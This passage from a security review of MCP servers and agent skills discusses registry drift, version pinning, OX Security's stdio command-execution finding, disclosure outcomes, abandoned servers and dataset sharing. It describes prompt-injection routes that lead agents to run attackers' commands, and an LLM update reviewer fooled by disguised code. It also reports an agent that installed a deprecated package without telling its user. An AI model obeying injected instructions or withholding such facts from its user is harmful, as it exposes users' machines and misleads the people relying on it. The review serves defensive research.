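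*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* describes two mistakes that are easy to make. The registry's publication date is that of the latest version, so it changes with every update. The study at first used that date as the server's age and got a result that looked reasonable but was wrong. The other mistake was that one program removed trailing spaces from descriptions before hashing them and another did not, so 34 of 781 descriptions appeared to have changed when they had not.

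Researchers who save time by rechecking only the apps that have changed most often will probably miss most later changes. In the same study, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the known servers that later changed their descriptions, and about 10% when new servers were included. Servers that had changed their descriptions before were nearly five times as likely to do so again, but only 5% had ever done so. The study recommends rechecking a server whenever its hash changes and regularly checking the full list. The registry had about 39 changed descriptions a day, so rechecking those servers takes little work.

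### What a marketplace can do

Marketplaces and hosts can limit the damage by pinning versions, so that users keep the examined version until they accept a new one, and by asking for consent again when something important changes. Kraishan recommends that the registry store tool definitions and require the user's approval for a new host name. Hosts could meanwhile remember a server's host name and the hashes of its packages, and warn the user if either changes. *Context Matters* recommends that marketplaces keep permanent copies of skills and that abandoned account names not be reused.

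These measures work against some kinds of drift and not others:

| What changes | Fixed version | Renewed consent |
|---|---|---|
| A skill's own files, as in the Zenity case | Stops it | Helps if the user examines the change |
| A page that a skill links to, as in AIR's test | Does not stop it | Nothing prompts the user |
| The code of a local tool | Stops it | Helps if the user examines the change |
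| The owner of a skill's repository | Stops it if the marketplace keeps its own copy | Helps if a change of owner triggers it |
| A remote server's host name | Warns the user if the host remembers the old name | Helps if the user can tell who owns the new one |
| The code on a remote server | Does not stop it | Nothing prompts the user |

Keeping an app at an approved version also delays security fixes, because the old version stays in use until someone approves the new one. Kan and colleagues tested a less strict approach that automatically accepted updates whose files closely resembled the approved version. One setting blocked all three harmful updates but also 22 of 40 legitimate ones, while another allowed all 40 legitimate updates but blocked only one harmful one.

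A language model that reviewed each update rejected 98.3% of the harmful ones, but only 6.7% when the researchers disguised the code. They conclude that permission should apply to the exact code that someone examined, and that the host should also limit what the tool can do. Checking a hash confirms only that the code is the approved version, which may still be unsafe.

Renewed consent works only if people read the requests. If a host asked about every change to a registry record, a user with ten typical servers would get about one request a week, at the registry's usual daily rate of change. Changes of host name are much rarer. Kraishan counted 441 across all servers in the registry's first 11 months. A host that asked only about those would seldom interrupt users, who would then be more likely to read its requests.

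## Reporting flaws and sharing the data

Researchers who find a dangerous app have to decide whom to tell. If the hobbyist's weather server fetches any address it receives, as Markdownify did, several parties could act, but each can solve only part of the problem.

| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The app's author | Fix the code or shut down the server | Make users replace old copies |
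| The marketplace | Remove the listing or add a warning | Delete copies that people have installed |
| The host's developer | Block the app or ask the user for approval | Protect people who use other hosts |
| The protocol's maintainers | Change the rules and the shared code | Make developers adopt the change |

When researchers find a flaw in an honest app, they normally tell the developer privately and publish after a set period, often 90 days. This embargo gives the developer time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it, and the deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry. A private report to the developer of a malicious app would only warn the attacker, so researchers report the app to the marketplace instead. When many apps share a flaw, the cause may be code they all use, and the parties may disagree about who should fix it.

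### OX Security's finding about local MCP servers

OX Security, which sells software-security tools, and Anthropic had such a disagreement in 2026 over how hosts start local MCP servers. The host supplies a command and its arguments, and an MCP development kit runs the command as a new program on the same machine. The host and the new program then exchange messages directly, an arrangement known as stdio. The kit can check whether a command starts an MCP server only by running it.

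According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an agent that let users add their own stdio servers by supplying a command. GPT Researcher ran any command it was given, and returned an error only afterwards if no MCP server had started. OX first suspected code from LangChain, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's development kits.

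OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes four ways for an attacker to exploit this:

- submitting a command through the web page of an AI tool that requires no login
- getting around the restrictions in tools that try to limit which commands can run
- using prompt injection against code editors such as Windsurf and Cursor
- listing a harmful server on a marketplace

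OX tested the last route by submitting a harmful trial server to 11 MCP registries, and 9 accepted it. Iqbal and colleagues had ruled out a similar test for plugins.

OX estimates that the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures reflect how widely people use MCP more than how many systems an attacker could break into. A system is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command, and a project that uses the kits just to build a server has no reason to launch one. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* omits "up to" and describes 200,000 servers as at risk.

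There is less direct evidence, but it is still serious. OX ran commands on six companies' live platforms and lists flaws in ten named products. Two of the ten have the same CVE number, which is probably a mistake.

### Whose job it was to fix

Anthropic told OX, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", explaining that the user has to approve the file change that adds the command. LangChain also said the behaviour was expected. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to make developers responsible for securing their own code.

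There is a good argument for Anthropic's position. The function is meant to run a program, and someone who installs a local server has already chosen to run its code. Many programming languages have a similar function, and when an app passes a stranger's text to one, programmers usually blame the app. OX Security suggested limiting the kits to commands from an approved list, but this may not help much, because an approved installer can still download and run almost anything. One of OX's own ten cases, in a product called Upsonic, gets past an approved list through the arguments to such an installer.

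Anthropic's answer makes sense for a code editor that asks its user before adding a server, but it doesn't fit every case. In GPT Researcher, a stranger may supply a command that runs on someone else's machine without the owner's approval. OX also says that its attack on Windsurf needed no action from the user.

OX's other main argument is that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to discover the same trap. A change to the shared code would protect many of them at once. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a precedent in which version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript kit turned on protection against DNS rebinding, and other projects gained that protection as they updated.

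Each product still has to fix its own way of accepting commands, so Anthropic is right that developers share the responsibility. But the kits could make the dangerous use harder, for example by refusing commands that arrive while the app is running unless the developer has explicitly allowed them. That would break some existing software, which may be part of why Anthropic declined. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that Anthropic's refusal suggests there is no easy fix that keeps everything working. OX has a commercial interest too, since its products now detect the pattern.

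### What happened after the reports

| What the researchers reported | Who received the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 157 malicious skills | Two marketplaces | All removed or no longer listed |
| 68 flaws in live MCP servers | The servers' developers | 19 public at publication, 49 under embargo |
| 10 flaws in products that start MCP servers | Each product's developers | 3 patched, 6 only reported, 1 with a warning |
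| The way MCP's kits run commands | Anthropic | No change to the design, but a new warning |
| Flaws in abandoned MCP servers | The maintainers of the old code | Report closed as out of scope |

The marketplaces had removed 147 of the 157 skills by the time Liu, Chen and colleagues submitted their paper, and dealt with the other ten later. But these marketplaces only index code hosted on GitHub, so removing a listing can leave the files online. The skills had gone undetected for about three months.

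Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, because marketplace operators can see complaints and download logs. The removals are weaker evidence than that, because an operator loses little by deleting an obscure skill that a university team has called malware, even without investigating it thoroughly.

Padilla reported the 68 flaws in live servers through GitHub's security advisories, which normally let a researcher contact a project's maintainers privately. An advisory became public when the maintainer responded or the 90 days ended, so some of the 19 public advisories may describe flaws that were not fixed. Padilla has not yet published response rates. Some developers fixed the problem within 24 hours, and others did not respond for weeks. Some had abandoned the code while copies of it were still running.

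When a project had no private channel, Padilla opened an issue on its GitHub page. Anyone can read an issue in a public project, so the report may alert attackers as well as the developer. Some servers may have disappeared before the report arrived, and their code can reappear at a new address that nobody connects with the old advisory.

A marketplace can remove a listing in one step, while a developer has to write and release a fix and then wait for users to install it. The difference between 157 of 157 and 19 of 68 therefore doesn't show that marketplaces are more responsible than developers.

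### Abandoned servers that agents still install

A report cannot lead to a fix if nobody maintains the app. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study by the security researchers Glow Labs, who call this problem MCPhantom. In one example, a developer wanted an MCP server for GitHub. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an old example server that Anthropic had published and then abandoned.

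Glow Labs examined real sessions in which coding agents had installed or suggested abandoned servers. In 98% of them, the server's name seems to have come from the agent's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old server. The study looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server, so the 98% does not measure how often agents make this mistake.

The researchers found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst was in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent start a different program instead of the browser and run the attacker's commands. The host allows this because the developer has already approved web browsing.

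The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. They said they would consider marking the package as deprecated, which would display a warning but still allow installation. Such a warning may not reach the user. In one session, the agent found that a package was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user. People and automated systems have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, though Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaws.

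Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Zorz that hosts could refuse abandoned servers, but that this would work only if every host did so. Updating what the models know would be expensive. He thinks only a fix from the packages' owners would protect people who keep using the old servers, but the owners have ruled that out.

### Why official records miss most of the problem

The four flaws have no CVE numbers, so someone who searched the official catalogue for them would find nothing. He and colleagues tried to build a dataset of MCP vulnerabilities from that catalogue, covering January 2025 to February 2026:

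1. A search for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" returned 119 records.
2. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 108.
3. Of these, 72 used "MCP" to mean something else, such as a type of chip packaging, which left 36.
4. Another 8 mentioned the protocol only in passing, which left 28.
5. The last 4 exclusions had incomplete or unconfirmed information, which left 24.

Of the 24 flaws, 11 were in MCP servers, 8 in programs that connect to servers and 5 in development kits. In the US National Vulnerability Database, which is built on the same catalogue, Shi and colleagues found 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers. The totals depend heavily on the search terms, the dates and the rules for excluding records.

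The paper mentions serious, well-known flaws in MCP Inspector, an official testing tool, and in mcp-remote, a program for connecting to remote servers. Neither is among the 24, although the paper says its filter kept every known high-severity case.

The dates are also unreliable, because 20 of the 24 records give only the year. He and colleagues assigned these to 1 January, so their chart shows 14 flaws in January 2025 that could have appeared at any time that year. They warn readers about this and describe the dataset as a starting point. They have added to it since the paper.

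Larger catalogues would still have gaps. A flaw enters the records only if somebody finds it, reports it and gets a CVE number. The owner of a remote server can fix a mistake without telling anyone. A malicious skill usually gets no number, because the catalogue lists flaws in software, not malware. When a company treats prompt injection as model behaviour, as OpenAI did with Wang and colleagues' report, there may be no flaw to record. An increase in the number of CVEs could therefore mean that MCP software became less safe, that more people use it, or that more researchers are looking for flaws.

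### Missing and changing data

Researchers need access to each other's data to check results. *Context Matters* could not find the labeled sets of skills that two earlier papers had promised, including the set from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the source of the 26.1% figure. It therefore could not test its own method on the same skills. Such a test would have helped show whether the studies disagreed because of their methods or because they had collected different skills.

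Nobody can rebuild most of these collections later. *Do Not Mention This to the User* released its collection program and its labels for the 157 malicious skills, but not the 98,380 skills it started with. A new collection in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills, so running the program again would not reproduce the 0.16% rate of malicious skills.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes a partial solution. The researchers copied the official registry on 14 July and 22 August and published summary totals for each date. They also drew a random sample of 400 servers from a list of 7,258, and recorded the random seed and a content hash of the list so that anyone repeating the draw can tell whether they have the same list. But outsiders cannot check from the totals alone whether the researchers classified a particular server correctly.

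### Openness without a target list

Publishing complete data would also help attackers, who could find targets in a list of servers with unfixed flaws and reuse working malware. Publishing names can hurt honest developers too. For example, Koc and colleagues name a skill for controlling Roku devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that ClawHub rated suspicious. They attribute the rating to poor disclosure rather than malice.

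Koc and colleagues published the files and public names of the 67,453 ClawHub skills, but replaced 387 values that looked like passwords or keys. This was sensible, since *Context Matters* found 12 working credentials in published skills. ClawHub's API also returned publishers' email addresses, which the website does not show. Publishing a marketplace's raw data could therefore expose details that people never meant to share.

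Redaction makes the results harder to reproduce. A scanner that looks for exposed passwords may not flag a file after the password is removed. The dataset therefore includes the original scanner results, but outsiders have to trust them where they depend on the removed text.

Liu, Chen and colleagues were more cautious. They replaced repository names with codes and kept the full malicious files private. Other researchers can request the files if they identify their institution, explain why they need them, and agree not to pass them on.

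For MCP servers, Kraishan released the patterns and settings used in the registry census, so others can repeat the scan. Researchers can also publish each server's result under a hash of its name. However, the registry's 21,643 names are public, so anyone could hash them all and match them to the results. Adding a secret key before hashing would prevent this, but outsiders could then only recount the results, not inspect the servers.

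Withholding the names of vulnerable servers also protects them less when the testing tool is public. Padilla released Corvus, the program used for the live-server tests, and an attacker could use it to find many of the same flaws. The best compromise is probably to publish the method immediately and withhold the names until the servers' owners have had time to fix the flaws. Researchers can name malicious apps sooner, because users need to know what to delete.

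### What to look for in a prevalence figure

The share of servers flagged as possibly vulnerable in *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of how MCP servers access files, depends heavily on the denominator. The researchers started with 21,097 listings from nine registries and selected 7,222 local open-source servers. They obtained scanner results for 4,292 of these and flagged 2,818. The flagged servers are 13.4% of the listings but 65.7% of the servers with results.

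The paper uses the 13.4%, which treats the 16,805 listings without results as if none had a problem. But it also gives the number left at each step and explains that its estimates describe open-source servers that people can run locally. A reader can therefore work out both percentages. Before relying on any figure of this kind, a reader should look for:

- what counted as a finding, such as a risky practice, an exploitable flaw or deliberate harm
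- which apps the study covers, on what date, and whether it counts listings, distinct apps or users
- how many apps the researchers lost at each step, and which total the percentage uses
- how many findings a person checked, and the scanner's precision and recall on similar apps
- how many findings came from a single publisher or campaign
- for apps that the researchers ran, the host, model, permissions and number of runs
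- the data and code needed to repeat the count, or a reason for withholding them
- who did the study and what they sell

Few studies provide all of this. A study that leaves out recall can still give a minimum, but a percentage has no clear meaning if the researchers do not explain what they counted or which total they used.
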